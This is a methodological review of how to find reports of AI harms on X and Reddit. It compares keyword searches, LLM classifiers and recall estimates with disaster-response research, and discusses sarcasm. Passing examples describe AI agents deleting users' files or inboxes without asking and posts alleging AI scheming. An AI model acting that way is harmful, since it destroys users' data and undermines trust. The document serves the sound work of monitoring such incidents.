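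The share of relevant posts that the search found is unknown. Olteanu and colleagues could measure recall because tweets with coordinates gave them a sample that didn't depend on their keywords. A similar check on X would be to drop the scheming and reaction terms, collect a random sample of posts that have an AI term and an image, and count the relevant ones that the full search missed. Relevant posts are so rare that the sample would have to be large. The 895 credible reports could also help prune the list of search terms, since a term that never appears in them probably adds only noise, but they can't reveal useful terms that the original search left out.

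### How the Reddit study chose its forums

Rowe and colleagues chose forums and ran a language model on every post of at least 50 words, rather than searching for keywords.

They started with 90 subreddits where they knew people discussed AI harms, including r/replika, r/scams, r/legaladvice and r/ClaudeAI. They used the first of their two hand-labelled sets, which came from these subreddits, to write instructions for the model. They then applied the instructions to a sample of posts from all active subreddits between 1 May and 30 June 2026, leaving out posts under 50 words and any subreddit with fewer than 60 remaining posts. They ranked the subreddits by the share of posts that described AI harm, kept the top 1,000, and collected posts from those for the full 18 months.

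Collecting posts by forum is similar to the location search in the CrisisLex experiment, which collected tweets by area. It can find a harm described in any words, but most of the posts it returns are irrelevant. The model classified 10 percent of them as being about AI harm, close to the 12 percent of tweets from the location search that concerned a disaster. The method also misses any posts outside the chosen forum.

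Rowe and colleagues ranked forums by the share of posts describing AI harm, so a small forum about chatbot addiction easily makes the list, while a huge general one may not. If 1 percent of 50,000 posts in a forum for nurses described AI harm, the forum would have 500 such posts but rank below one with 30 out of 100. Ranking by share keeps the cost down and suits a study of what worries people who discuss AI, but it is less suitable for finding harms among people who rarely discuss it.

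The researchers also picked forums that were rich in harm posts in the last two months of the study, then used them to look back over the previous 16. A forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but had few by May 2026 could have been left out, while one where complaints had only recently become common would be included. This could make complaints appear to grow faster than they did. Choosing forums from a sample spread over the whole period would reduce the problem.

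Language models have become cheap enough to classify every post. Classifying 5.75 million posts cost $2,632, or about 46 cents per thousand, and the entire analysis cost $3,515. Abrahams and colleagues needed 30 working days to label 4,500 threads by hand and estimated that labelling all 1.6 million threads in their three forums would take 27 person-years. For a team that already has the posts, filtering by keyword now saves little money and misses reports that a model would have identified. Keywords are still useful when a platform limits what a team can collect or charges for it.

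### What both searches miss

The 50-word minimum in the Reddit study removes posts that may not contain enough context for a model to judge. Abrahams and colleagues used the same minimum but applied it to a whole thread, so a one-line report could qualify if other people replied at length. Rowe and colleagues left out all comments because their data included only some of them. The Reddit study would therefore drop a post that says "it told my mum to stop taking her tablets" even if its author had answered questions from 40 people in the comments. The X study has no minimum length. A 50-word minimum would not suit X because a standard post there has room for only about 50 words.

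Harms that have no name yet are hard to find with any word list, because a lexicon can only be built from examples that somebody has labelled. Posts about floods and bombings share enough vocabulary ("people killed", "state emergency") that a list built from one can help find the other, but a list built from posts about deleted files probably would not find people grieving for a discontinued AI companion. The Reddit study found thousands of posts about this kind of grief because its model was designed to detect harm in general and it covered several forums for users of AI companions.

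A team could estimate the size of this problem by adapting the CrisisLex test. It would build a list from every known type of AI harm except one, count how many posts about the omitted type the list finds, and repeat this for each type. If the lists usually missed those posts, the team would know not to rely on such a list for new types of harm. The team could also expand its list over time, as Olteanu and colleagues did using posts from the first three hours of a crisis. Harms that spread slowly have no such starting window, so the team could instead add terms each week from the latest confirmed reports. Someone would have to check the additions, because a single viral story could fill the list with its own vocabulary.

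Neither search can find people who don't know that an AI system was involved, because the X study requires an AI term and the Reddit study excludes posts that don't mention an AI tool. Some people in the Reddit data did suspect software, such as delivery drivers who blamed an algorithm for their pay and job applicants who were interviewed by an AI. But an applicant who gets an ordinary rejection letter has no reason to mention AI, even if a program made the decision, and neither does someone who believes that a cloned voice on the phone really was their grandson's. This is less of a problem with car defects, since a driver whose brakes fail knows that the problem is with the car.

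A monitor could instead search for posts about outcomes, such as job applications rejected within minutes. Most of the results would have nothing to do with AI, and only the employer could say which ones did. Such a search might be worthwhile if the monitor already had reason to suspect a particular system, but it would not work as a general method.

### Access to X and Reddit in late 2026

Twitter's free live feed made much of the early disaster research possible. Since Elon Musk bought the company, X has restricted access to its interface for programmers and introduced subscriptions that could cost several thousand dollars, according to *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?* (Onizuka, 2026). By October 2026, it was charging $0.20 to publish a single link automatically. A monitor mainly needs to read posts, not publish them, but any charge for reading makes an imprecise search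 expensive. At a hypothetical price of half a cent per post, the X study's 3.39 million posts would cost about $17,000, almost five times what Rowe and colleagues spent on running their model. About $16,000 of that would go on posts that the first screening discarded.

Reddit has charged for large-scale use of its API since 2023. Rowe and colleagues instead used an existing crawl of Reddit's public pages, which follows the site's instructions to crawlers and takes account of posts that users later delete. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the organisation that runs the crawl, so a university group or a small charity might not be able to repeat the study.

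Platform terms and privacy concerns also limit what researchers can share. Olteanu and colleagues shared the ID numbers of their labelled tweets, so anyone who wants to read the tweets has to fetch them from X again, and some will have disappeared. Rowe and colleagues are releasing summaries written by their model instead of the original posts, partly to comply with Reddit's terms and partly so that nobody can trace the users. The summaries are useful for studying which harms people describe, but much less useful for building a lexicon, because the wording is the model's rather than the users'.

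European law may make access easier for some researchers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to data, including public posts. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and researcher-access obligations and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That puts the deadline in January 2027. X is also challenging a €120 million fine for breaching the EU's transparency rules, and the US government has said it will support the challenge, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

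Even if X carries out the plan in full, a study of AI harms might not qualify. The Act grants access for research on systemic risks in the EU that arise from a platform's own service or from the way people use it. Research on sexual deepfakes that spread on X would probably qualify. A researcher studying coding assistants that wipe people's laptops would have a harder case to make, because the only connection with X is that the owners complained there.

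## Classifying posts and measuring what the classifier misses

A search like the one in the X study returns far more posts than anyone can read, so a program has to sort them. Disaster researchers have put much of their technical effort into this step. Of the 292 systems that Lewis and colleagues counted in papers from 2020 to 2024, 202 were classifiers. Finding out how many posts a classifier wrongly flagged is still much easier than finding out how many relevant posts it discarded, because there can be millions of discarded posts to check.

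### From counting words to writing prompts

Early classifiers counted n-grams. The program learns a weight for each word or phrase from labelled posts, positive if the phrase is more common in relevant posts and negative if it is more common in the others. Logistic regression, a standard method of this kind, adds up the weights of the phrases in a new post and turns the total into a probability:

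$$P(\text{relevant})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1+w_2+\dots)}}$$

The $w$ terms are the weights of the phrases that occur in the post, and $b$ is a starting value, which is low when relevant posts are rare. In an invented example, $b$ is −5, "deleted my" has a weight of 3, "without asking" has a weight of 3.5, and "my account" has a weight of −2. "It deleted my folder without asking" totals 1.5, which gives a probability of 82 percent. "I deleted my account" totals −4, which gives about 2 percent. A keyword search for "deleted my" would return both. But "it wiped my folder" stays at −5, which gives less than 1 percent, if none of its phrases occurred in the labelled posts.

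AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response) is a free platform that Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014) describe in *AIDR*. It used single words and two-word phrases in this way and collected its labels during the disaster. After an earthquake in Pakistan in September 2013, OCHA asked the team to run it on tweets with any of five hashtags. Volunteers labelled about 1,000 tweets in roughly six hours. Only about 200 were informative, but from these the classifier reached an AUC of up to 80 percent. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen relevant post higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing would get 50 percent. It does not depend on the base rate, so a classifier with a good AUC can still have poor precision when relevant posts are rare.

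AIDR also tried to send volunteers the tweets whose labels would improve the classifier most, a method called active learning. According to *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016), AIDR's developers used it to collect tweets from 19 crises between 2013 and 2015, and OCHA used it too.

Later teams instead took language models already trained on a large body of text and trained them further on labelled posts, which is called fine-tuning. Such a model can treat "wiped" much like "deleted" even if only one of the words appears in the labelled posts. Both 2026 studies of AI harms prompted a large model instead. This requires no training examples, but a team still needs labelled posts to measure how well the prompt works.

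### When a classifier meets a new disaster

AIDR's developers asked for new labels for each disaster because classifiers trained on past disasters lose accuracy even when the new one is similar. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) reports the same problem for a classifier that used sequences of three or four characters. It did well on unseen tweets about the disaster it was trained on, but worse on every topic when the tweets were about a different disaster.

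*Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis* (2020) shows how much a classifier's accuracy can drop on disasters it wasn't trained on. A model fine-tuned to recognise informative tweets from Hurricane Dorian correctly classified 82 percent of tweets about floods in Sri Lanka, but only 60 percent of those about Hurricane Maria and 54 percent of those about Hurricane Harvey, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

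Oddly, a model trained on one hurricane did much better on a flood than on two other hurricanes, partly because the datasets define "informative" differently. The model rejected one tweet that human labellers had accepted, but that was correct under the definition it had learned, which required some mention of humanitarian help. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the change of labels rather than the change of disaster, and the published figures don't separate the two.

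*Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages* (2016) found that adding old labels to new ones improved results in most cases. In a few cases it made the classifier worse, so the paper recommends trying the old labels on a small test set first.

Hanny, Schmidt and Resch (2024), in *Active Learning for Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets*, compared several ways of handling a new disaster. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on about 179,000 tweets, made up of CrisisLex data and machine translations of it. They then tested it on 192 tweets from the area of the 2021 floods in Germany and 364 from the 2023 forest fires in Chile. For active learning, people labelled 20 tweets to begin with and another 20 in each of ten rounds, or 220 in total. The table shows the share of tweets that each method classified correctly:

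| Method | CrisisLex tweets | German floods | Chilean fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70% | 96% | 71% |
| Generic fine-tuning | 94% | 95% | 66% |
| Active learning alone | 59% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning, then active learning | 94% | 96% | 80% |

On the Chilean fires, the fine-tuned model did worse than a short list of keywords, perhaps because only two of the 20 disasters in its training data were wildfires. Another 220 labels raised its accuracy by 14 percentage points, but accuracy fell during the first few rounds of labeling and again, sharply, after the ninth. A team that stopped one round earlier would have had a much worse classifier.

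The German column shows why accuracy is a poor measure of what a filter misses. Keywords and the combined method were both 96 percent accurate, but keywords found 71 percent of the tweets about the flood and the combined method found 83 percent. Most of the tweets were about other things, so missing some of the relevant ones barely affected accuracy. For Chile, Hanny and colleagues had already narrowed the tweets to those containing "incendio", "fuego" or "fire", so the results there don't cover posts without any of these words.

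*Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) traces some of these failures to words that identify an event without describing what happened, such as place names, numbers and the keywords that researchers searched for. A classifier might learn that "Houston" signals a relevant tweet, which would not help it find tweets about a disaster in Chile. The study reduces the influence of such words with a separate "bias model" and adds a component to stop common types of disaster from dominating.

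Product names could cause the same problem in posts about AI. If most of the labelled reports of deleted files involve one coding assistant, a classifier may learn to rely on that assistant's name and miss the same failure in a newly released product. A team could replace every product name with the same placeholder before training. It could also test the classifier on products that aren't in the training data, much as disaster researchers test models on disasters excluded from training.

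### How well prompted models do

Prompted models avoid some of these problems, but their results vary widely between categories. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 15,160 tweets from HumAID. The models did better on tweets from English-speaking countries than on those from other countries, and the three GPT models were weakest on floods. Adding examples to the prompt generally made little difference. GPT-4o put 24 percent of urgent requests into the category for rescue and donation work, often because it confused a call for volunteers with a report that people were already volunteering.

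A similar pattern appears in smaller models, which a relief team could run on its own equipment. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on HumAID's ten categories. The model classified 42 percent of posts correctly with only a prompt, 64 percent with labelled examples in the prompt, and 80 percent after the researchers fine-tuned about 2 percent of its parameters on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning is clearly worthwhile for a team that has thousands of labels and stable categories, but people monitoring AI harms usually have neither.

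Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the pairs of categories that caused the most confusion. It got 22 percent right overall, and only 3 percent for the pair "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian". They conclude that the categories are ambiguous and that merging some might help more than improving the model. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because choosing between the two labels at random would get about half right. The labellers may have followed a rule that the prompt didn't state, or the test may have consisted mainly of tweets that a model had already got wrong.

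Putting the labellers' own instructions in the prompt doesn't solve this. Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, did so with seven models small enough for a laptop. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best model scored 0.894 for reports of injured or dead people, but only 0.394 for urgent requests. Another model, Gemma2, found 82 percent of the urgent requests, but its precision was 9 percent, so it flagged about ten other tweets for every real request. Molek and colleagues found that neither the order of the categories nor the wording of their definitions explained the difference between the two categories. Urgent requests may score lower partly because the collection contains far fewer of them than casualty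 reports.

They also tried a second filter, which scored tweets by how many of six useful details they included, such as the location, the hazards and the number of people in need. Among 1,651 urgent requests, only 18 included four details and none included more. Gemma 3 flagged 97 tweets, including 16 of the 18, so a responder would have had 94 percent fewer tweets to read. The reference scores came from GPT-4o, whose answers one of the researchers had checked on 60 tweets. With only 18 tweets to find, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 65 to 99 percent.

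Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare categories. Only 358 of the 76,484 tweets that Han and colleagues used were about missing or found people, so a classifier that never used that label would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Selecting the data can also make a classifier look better. *Towards Reliable Disaster Detection* (Shaik and Oussalah, 2025) reached 93 percent on a set of posts filtered for images that matched the text. A live monitor also has to handle the posts that such a filter removes.

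### The X study's two filters

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two language models in sequence. A fast, cheap model read all 3,391,950 posts and rated each one's signs of scheming as none, low, medium or high, with instructions to choose the higher rating when in doubt. It passed 183,420 posts to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored them and any text in their images, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Of these, 895 reached the cutoff score of 5.

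If the stronger model cost 20 times as much per post, using both filters would cost about a tenth as much as running the stronger model on every post.

A second filter also helps with rarity. The precision of any classifier depends on its recall $r$, the share of irrelevant posts it wrongly flags $f$, and the base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

Suppose the 895 posts were all genuine reports and the only ones in the collection. A single classifier with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would find about 806 of them and wrongly flag about 33,900 other posts. Only 2.3 percent of the flagged posts would be genuine. For half of the flagged posts to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 4,200 irrelevant posts.

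If the same classifier ran only on the 183,420 posts that passed the first screening, and these included all 895 genuine reports, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms. Its precision would be 31 percent, only because the screening had removed so many irrelevant posts.

Opus 4.6 flagged only 0.49 percent of the posts it read, so its false-alarm rate must have been below 1 percent. But even a rate of 0.2 percent would mean that about 365 of the 895 reports were false, including any jokes the model took literally. The 52 posts in the study's evaluation can't show whether the rate was that high or close to zero.

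Less is known about the first screening, which discarded 3,208,530 posts. The model was told to aim for high recall, but the evaluation covers only the scoring step, so it doesn't show whether the screening achieved this. The study describes the posts that passed in the same words it uses to define "high", so posts rated "medium" seem to have been discarded, although they describe "a specific AI behaviour that seems unexpected or concerning" with limited evidence. If one in 10,000 discarded posts deserved a score of 5, the screening missed about 320 reports and its recall was about 74 percent.

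### What the Reddit filter missed

Rowe and colleagues had two researchers review 50 posts that their model had flagged as describing AI harm and 50 that it had discarded. The study reports a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. These figures imply that 35 of the flagged posts were about AI harm and one of the discarded posts was too, so the model found 35 of the 36 posts about AI harm in the sample.

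The precision is a fair estimate for the flagged posts, but the recall doesn't apply to the whole collection. Half of the sample was unflagged, while the collection contained nine times as many unflagged posts as flagged ones. According to the study's cost table, the model classified 5,754,505 posts. It flagged 574,761, which leaves 5,179,744 unflagged. Each of the 35 correct detections therefore represents about 11,500 posts, and the one miss represents about 104,000. Weighting them accordingly gives:

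$$\text{recall}=\frac{0.70\times574{,}761}{0.70\times574{,}761+0.02\times5{,}179{,}744}\approx0.80$$

Rowe and colleagues do not report this 80 percent figure, which is recalculated from the published counts. It is very uncertain because it rests on one miss in a sample of 50, for which the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.05 to 10.6 percent. The model could therefore have missed between about 2,600 and 550,000 posts, which would put recall between 99 and 42 percent, even if precision were exactly 70 percent. A second miss in the sample would have lowered the estimate from 80 to 66 percent. The two researchers initially disagreed about ten of the 100 posts, so one judgement could easily have been different.

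The lower recall could damage the study's taxonomy, because the posts the model missed may differ from the ones it found. A model is probably more likely to miss harms that the prompt's writers didn't anticipate, and the study was designed to find such harms.

A precision of 70 percent means that about 172,000 of the flagged posts were not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this to keep recall high, and relied on the later categorization step to remove the irrelevant posts. There is some evidence that this worked. When they checked 60 posts that had been through that step, every post had at least one correct category, which would be very unlikely if 30 percent were still irrelevant. But the "user frustration" category is so broad that it could be correct for a post that describes no real harm.

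### Whether models agree with experts

To choose a model for scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had nine models score the 52 posts that their two experts had scored. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. The experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus. Three other models also showed "substantial" agreement with the consensus (above 0.60), four showed moderate agreement and one showed only fair agreement. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent when it scored the same posts three times, and averaging its scores with another model's didn't improve the results.

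This doesn't mean that the model judges posts better than an expert does. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and an average contains less random error than either score alone. For raters with the same mean score, quadratic weighted kappa is twice the covariance of their scores divided by the sum of their variances. If each expert's scores have a variance of 1 and their errors are independent, the average has a variance of 0.85, and a third expert of the same quality would agree with it at:

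$$\frac{2\times0.70}{1+0.85}\approx0.76$$

The model therefore did about as well as a third expert would. Its score of 0.77 is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a smaller test, using cases from the AI Incident Database instead of social media posts. Two experts and eight models classified ten incidents under five schemes, including harm severity and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on three of the schemes without changes to the prompt, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level.

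The team then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clarifications to the prompt. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five schemes. But the team tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents it had used to write it, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to check this in a larger study by holding back some incidents. The experts also agreed so little with each other on severity that their agreement is an easy standard to match.

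Neither test shows how well a model performs when most of the material is irrelevant. MIT's ten cases were all known incidents, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked their 52 posts by hand. In the real collection, almost every post that reached Opus 4.6 scored below the cutoff, so a model can agree closely with experts on a balanced test and still produce a list in which many of the reports are false positives.

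### How to sample the discarded posts

A monitor should have people check a random sample of the posts discarded at each stage. Reviewers in the Reddit study saw what the classifier had decided, but these reviewers shouldn't. Mixing flagged and unflagged posts and hiding the labels takes no extra work.

The sample should be larger when misses are rarer. Again assuming 70 percent precision, if Rowe and colleagues had checked 2,000 unflagged posts and found 40 misses, the estimated recall would still be 80 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 74 to 84 percent. At a minute per post, each reviewer would need about 33 hours, which is reasonable for a dataset that other researchers will use.

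The X study would need a much larger sample. When a random sample of $n$ posts contains no misses, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is roughly $3/n$. To show that the first screening had at least 90 percent recall, the team would have to rule out more than about 100 misses among 3.2 million posts, which would take a sample of about 97,000 posts with no misses. It would be more practical to have the stronger model score the sample and have people read the posts it flags. At a hypothetical two cents per post, the scoring would cost about $1,900. People should also read a few hundred of the posts that both models rejected, because this method can't detect posts that both models missed.

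The monitor can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. In the X study, that would mean the posts rated "medium". The monitor then estimates the misses in each group separately and adds them up:

$$\text{missed posts}=\sum_s N_s\,\frac{m_s}{n_s}$$

$N_s$ is the number of discarded posts in group $s$, $n_s$ is the number that people checked, and $m_s$ is the number of misses they found. If 200,000 posts were rated "medium" and a check of 2,000 found four misses, the estimate for that group would be 400 misses. The monitor still has to sample the posts rated "none", because that group is the largest and even a tiny miss rate there can produce more misses than all the other groups combined.

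The monitor can also test the filter on posts about incidents that a journalist or an incident database has already recorded. If the filter drops several of them, something is wrong. Keeping them all shows only that it recognises well-documented cases, which are probably the easiest.

The monitor must also calculate recall across the whole process, because each stage can lose relevant posts. If a search finds 60 percent of the relevant posts, a first screening keeps 80 percent of those, and the scoring step accepts 80 percent of the rest, the final list contains about 38 percent of the relevant posts. The monitor should repeat these checks whenever it changes a model or prompt, and when a major new AI product comes out, since people may describe its failures in ways that the earlier samples didn't include.

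## Sarcasm, jokes and figurative language

Classifiers make some of their mistakes on posts whose authors didn't mean them literally. Such posts cause three separate problems, which these invented examples illustrate:

| Problem | In a disaster | With an AI system | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | "The crowd was on fire" | "Claude killed it on my essay" | False alarm |
| Joke about something that never happened | "Shark in the car park, send help" | A made-up chat in which a chatbot fires its user | False alarm |
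| Sarcastic report of something that did happen | "Love having a pool in my kitchen" | "Great, my assistant tidied my inbox. All of it. Forever." | Miss |

A filter that removes every post that sounds like a joke will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also miss real harms that people report jokingly.

### What disaster researchers found

Kruspe and colleagues describe a collection of about 10,000 tweets containing words such as "ablaze" and "pandemonium". Labellers judged about 28 percent of them irrelevant, although that figure doesn't show how many were metaphors. People also use words for one disaster to describe another. *Framing COVID-19* (2020) found tweets that described the pandemic in terms of storms, monsters and war, so a search for storm words in early 2020 would have returned some posts about the pandemic.

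A team can measure such false alarms by running its filter on posts from a period without the events it is meant to detect. Kruspe and colleagues mention a test collection that includes 5 million tweets from a period without disasters, so any tweet that a filter flags there is a mistake. AI products have no such period once they are in use, but a team could run its filter on posts from before a product existed. A post from 2015 that mentions "Claude" or "cursor" can't be about the AI product of that name. This test would reveal false alarms caused by names and metaphors, but not those caused by jokes about AI.

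Researchers don't agree on whether jokes count as relevant. In one collection of tweets about Hurricane Sandy, the "relevant" label covers jokes and speculation as well as useful information. A classifier trained on those labels would keep jokes, which is more useful for studying public reaction than for rescue work.

The most direct evidence on sarcasm comes from *Sarcasm Detection in a Disaster Context* (Sosea, Li and Caragea, 2023). Five workers labelled each of 15,000 random tweets from a collection about Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, and a majority found sarcasm in 820 of them, or 5.5 percent. Much of it targeted politicians or people who didn't seem to care, but some of the sarcastic tweets contained useful information. One user mocked a neighbour who was posting hurricane tips on Facebook after evacuating and leaving a yard "full of projectiles", which is a real hazard.

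The best classifier that Sosea and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.759 and a recall of 0.752, but they tested it on a set in which half the tweets were sarcastic. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24 percent of the sincere tweets. If it performed equally well on the original mix, its precision would be:

$$\frac{0.752\times0.055}{0.752\times0.055+0.239\times0.945}\approx0.15$$

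About 85 percent of the tweets it flagged as sarcastic would therefore be sincere. A relief team that used it to remove sarcasm would lose nearly a quarter of its sincere tweets.

A standard model was worse at detecting sarcasm in hurricane tweets when it was trained on other kinds of posts. It scored an F1 of 0.70 when trained on hurricane tweets, but only 0.55 when trained on general tweets and 0.51 when trained on Reddit posts. With 200 sarcastic and 200 non-sarcastic labelled examples, plus unlabelled hurricane tweets, a model reached 0.69. A team monitoring AI harms might therefore need only a few hundred labelled examples, but they would have to be posts about AI.

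### How well newer models detect sarcasm

Large language models do much better on some tests, but they can miss sarcasm. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 low-cost models on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. Each model labelled posts as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a description of procedure. On a balanced half of the posts, the models found 52 percent of the sarcastic ones on average, compared with 93 to 96 percent for each of the other labels. One sarcastic post praised a study's "exceptional" robustness and mentioned that the result held as long as participant 12 stayed in the sample. Only about a fifth of the models labelled it as sarcasm, and the rest labelled it as sincere praise.

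Individual models varied widely around this average. On a harder set of 500 sarcastic posts, several models found all of them, while Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, found 4 percent. Price explains little of this variation, and two models at similar prices can differ greatly. One model that found 99.6 percent cost $1.59 per 50,000 posts, so it could process the text of all 3.39 million posts in the X study for about $108. A team that uses a cheap model for its first screening should therefore test that model on sarcasm.

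These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real posts. Haman kept a post only if three stronger models gave it the same label, which removed the ambiguous cases. The prompt also offered "sarcastic critique" as an answer, so the models did not have to detect sarcasm unprompted. The post itself also usually contained the evidence that the praise was insincere.

Images make the task harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash found every post in Haman's harder set, but it scored only 0.27 for sarcasm in *Seeing is Not Understanding* (2025), which tests models on images combined with text. That score came from a task that required a deeper understanding of the author's intent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.63, and sarcasm was the hardest emotion for every model. *Commander-GPT* (2025) reports F1 scores from 55 to a little over 72 percent on sarcasm in images and text, and little benefit from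 elaborate step-by-step prompts. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but this weakness still matters for the X study, in which the evidence is usually a screenshot and the joke may be in the caption.

Some sarcasm is impossible to detect without knowing what happened. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for sarcastic tweets they had written and an explanation of each. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and explained that the author had berated them in front of the audience. Nothing in the tweet shows this, so a better model would not necessarily detect the sarcasm.

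People also have difficulty recognising sarcasm. When three other readers judged each tweet in a test set, their majority verdicts had an F1 score of only 0.616 against the labels given by the people who wrote the tweets. Oprea and Magdy also examined an older collection, whose labellers had seen the tweets without hashtags such as "#sarcasm". They had labelled 58 percent of the tweets that originally carried such a hashtag as not sarcastic. Indian linguists who relabelled that collection disagreed with the original American labellers more than people from the same country disagreed with each other.

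### Why complaints about AI are harder

People complaining about a product can easily be ironic by repeating its advertising. If a company promises an assistant that will tidy your inbox, a customer who has lost every email can write that it tidied their inbox. Oprea and Magdy mention an earlier collection with 486 sarcastic Amazon reviews, so the habit is older than chatbots. No one seems to have published a figure for how many complaints about AI are ironic.

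An ironic author also tends to avoid the words that a search depends on. The inbox post uses "tidied" where a literal report would use "deleted", so it matches none of the X study's terms for deception or shock. It doesn't match the AI terms either, because "assistant" isn't one of them. At only ten words, it would also be too short for the Reddit study. The X study's reaction terms include "skynet", "terminator" and "overlords", which people often use in jokes. Its search therefore probably collects many jokes about AI and misses some sarcastic reports of real failures.

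People also stage chatbot conversations as jokes. They can edit a screenshot or tell the chatbot beforehand what to say, and the result may look just like an accidental failure. Jokes about floods, by contrast, rarely come with a convincing photograph of the water. Rowe and colleagues started from forums that include r/aifails and r/DumbAI, whose names suggest that people go there partly to laugh at AI. Many of the failures posted there may still be real, even when people share them as entertainment.

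Role-play can also look like misconduct. A user who asks a chatbot to play a kidnapper will get threats, and a screenshot of those threats may leave out the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model not to count extended role-play about sentience or "breaking free" or posts by users who seemed paranoid as credible evidence. That rule makes sense in a search for scheming, but a general monitor of AI harms couldn't use it, because someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may write that kind of post.

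A filter also couldn't simply leave out role-play forums, because people post there about real grief over fictional characters. More than half of the Reddit study's posts about grief for a lost AI companion came from three forums, one of which was r/CharacterAI, where people talk about chatbots that play characters.

### The cost of rejecting jokes

In the X study's instructions, Shaffer Shane and colleagues treated humour mainly as a source of false alarms. They told the first screening model to give a "low" rating to "jokes/memes that reference AI behaviour" and a "high" rating to posts with screenshots of concerning behaviour. A sarcastic caption above a genuine screenshot fits both descriptions. The model was supposed to err on the high side, so it should have let such posts through, but this is untested.

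Jokes and memes score 0 under the scoring rubric. The full prompt makes an exception for humorous posts that "also happen to provide credible evidence", but a later instruction is to score anything that is very clearly a joke 0 "and move on quickly". A model could follow either instruction. The rule is strict partly because Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider jokes and memes more likely to contain fake transcripts. They don't report separate results for humorous posts in their evaluation of the scoring step, so it is unclear how many real incidents the rule removed.

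As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 out of 100 real reports are sarcastic, and a filter catches 90 percent of the literal reports and 50 percent of the sarcastic ones. It finds 72 literal reports and 10 sarcastic ones, so its overall recall is 82 percent. If it rejected every sarcastic post, recall would fall to 72 percent.

Even with an overall recall of 82 percent, the filter would disproportionately miss reports from the communities that joke most. Suppose two forums each have 100 real reports, with 5 sarcastic ones in the first and 50 in the second. The same filter would find 88 in the first and 70 in the second, so the second would appear to have fewer problems. The Reddit study selected forums by their share of harm posts, so it might have left out a forum like the second.

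The loss could also vary by country. According to *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), models trained on English from countries where most people speak it natively do worse on English from countries where it is mainly a second language, especially at detecting sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) also lists cultural nuance as a remaining difficulty for large language models. A filter might therefore miss more sarcastic reports from India than from Britain, even if people in both countries used sarcasm equally often.

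### Possible remedies

A monitor can label a post as humorous without discarding it. *Figurative Usage Detection of Symptom Words to Improve Personal Health Mention Detection* (2019) tested two ways of using a figurative-language detector to help find tweets in which people mentioned their own health. Results got worse when the detector ran as a separate first step, but improved when the health classifier received the detector's output as an extra input. The paper suggests trying the same for disasters, where a sentence such as "my heart is on fire" could mislead a filter.

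The monitor should also record separately whether a post is humorous and whether it claims that something really happened. *FigSIM* (2026) similarly labels memes about suicide for irony, puns and metaphor, and separately for severity. A meme can be ironic and still show that someone is at serious risk. The study's best model for detecting figurative language was not its best for judging severity, so people building a monitor may need to test models on each question.

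Requiring evidence also helps. The X study's prompt includes the instruction "score the behaviour, not the reaction". Under that rule, a log of an AI agent emptying an inbox should get the same score whether the caption is sarcastic or furious. This fits the finding from car forums that angry language didn't identify the dangerous defects. Requiring evidence doesn't help with sarcastic posts that have no attachment, and it can't rule out a staged screenshot. To recognise role-play, the reviewer needs the earlier part of the conversation, which a share link is much more likely to show than a screenshot.

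Reading the replies can settle some cases. Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020), in *Reactive Supervision*, searched Twitter for replies containing "being sarcastic". If a reply said "I was being sarcastic" and its author had written exactly one earlier tweet in the thread, they labelled that tweet as sarcastic. They checked 200 of these labels, and 98.5 percent were correct. They also gave a classifier the surrounding tweets, which raised its accuracy from 71 to 75 percent. Nearly all the gain came from replies by people who had missed the sarcasm.

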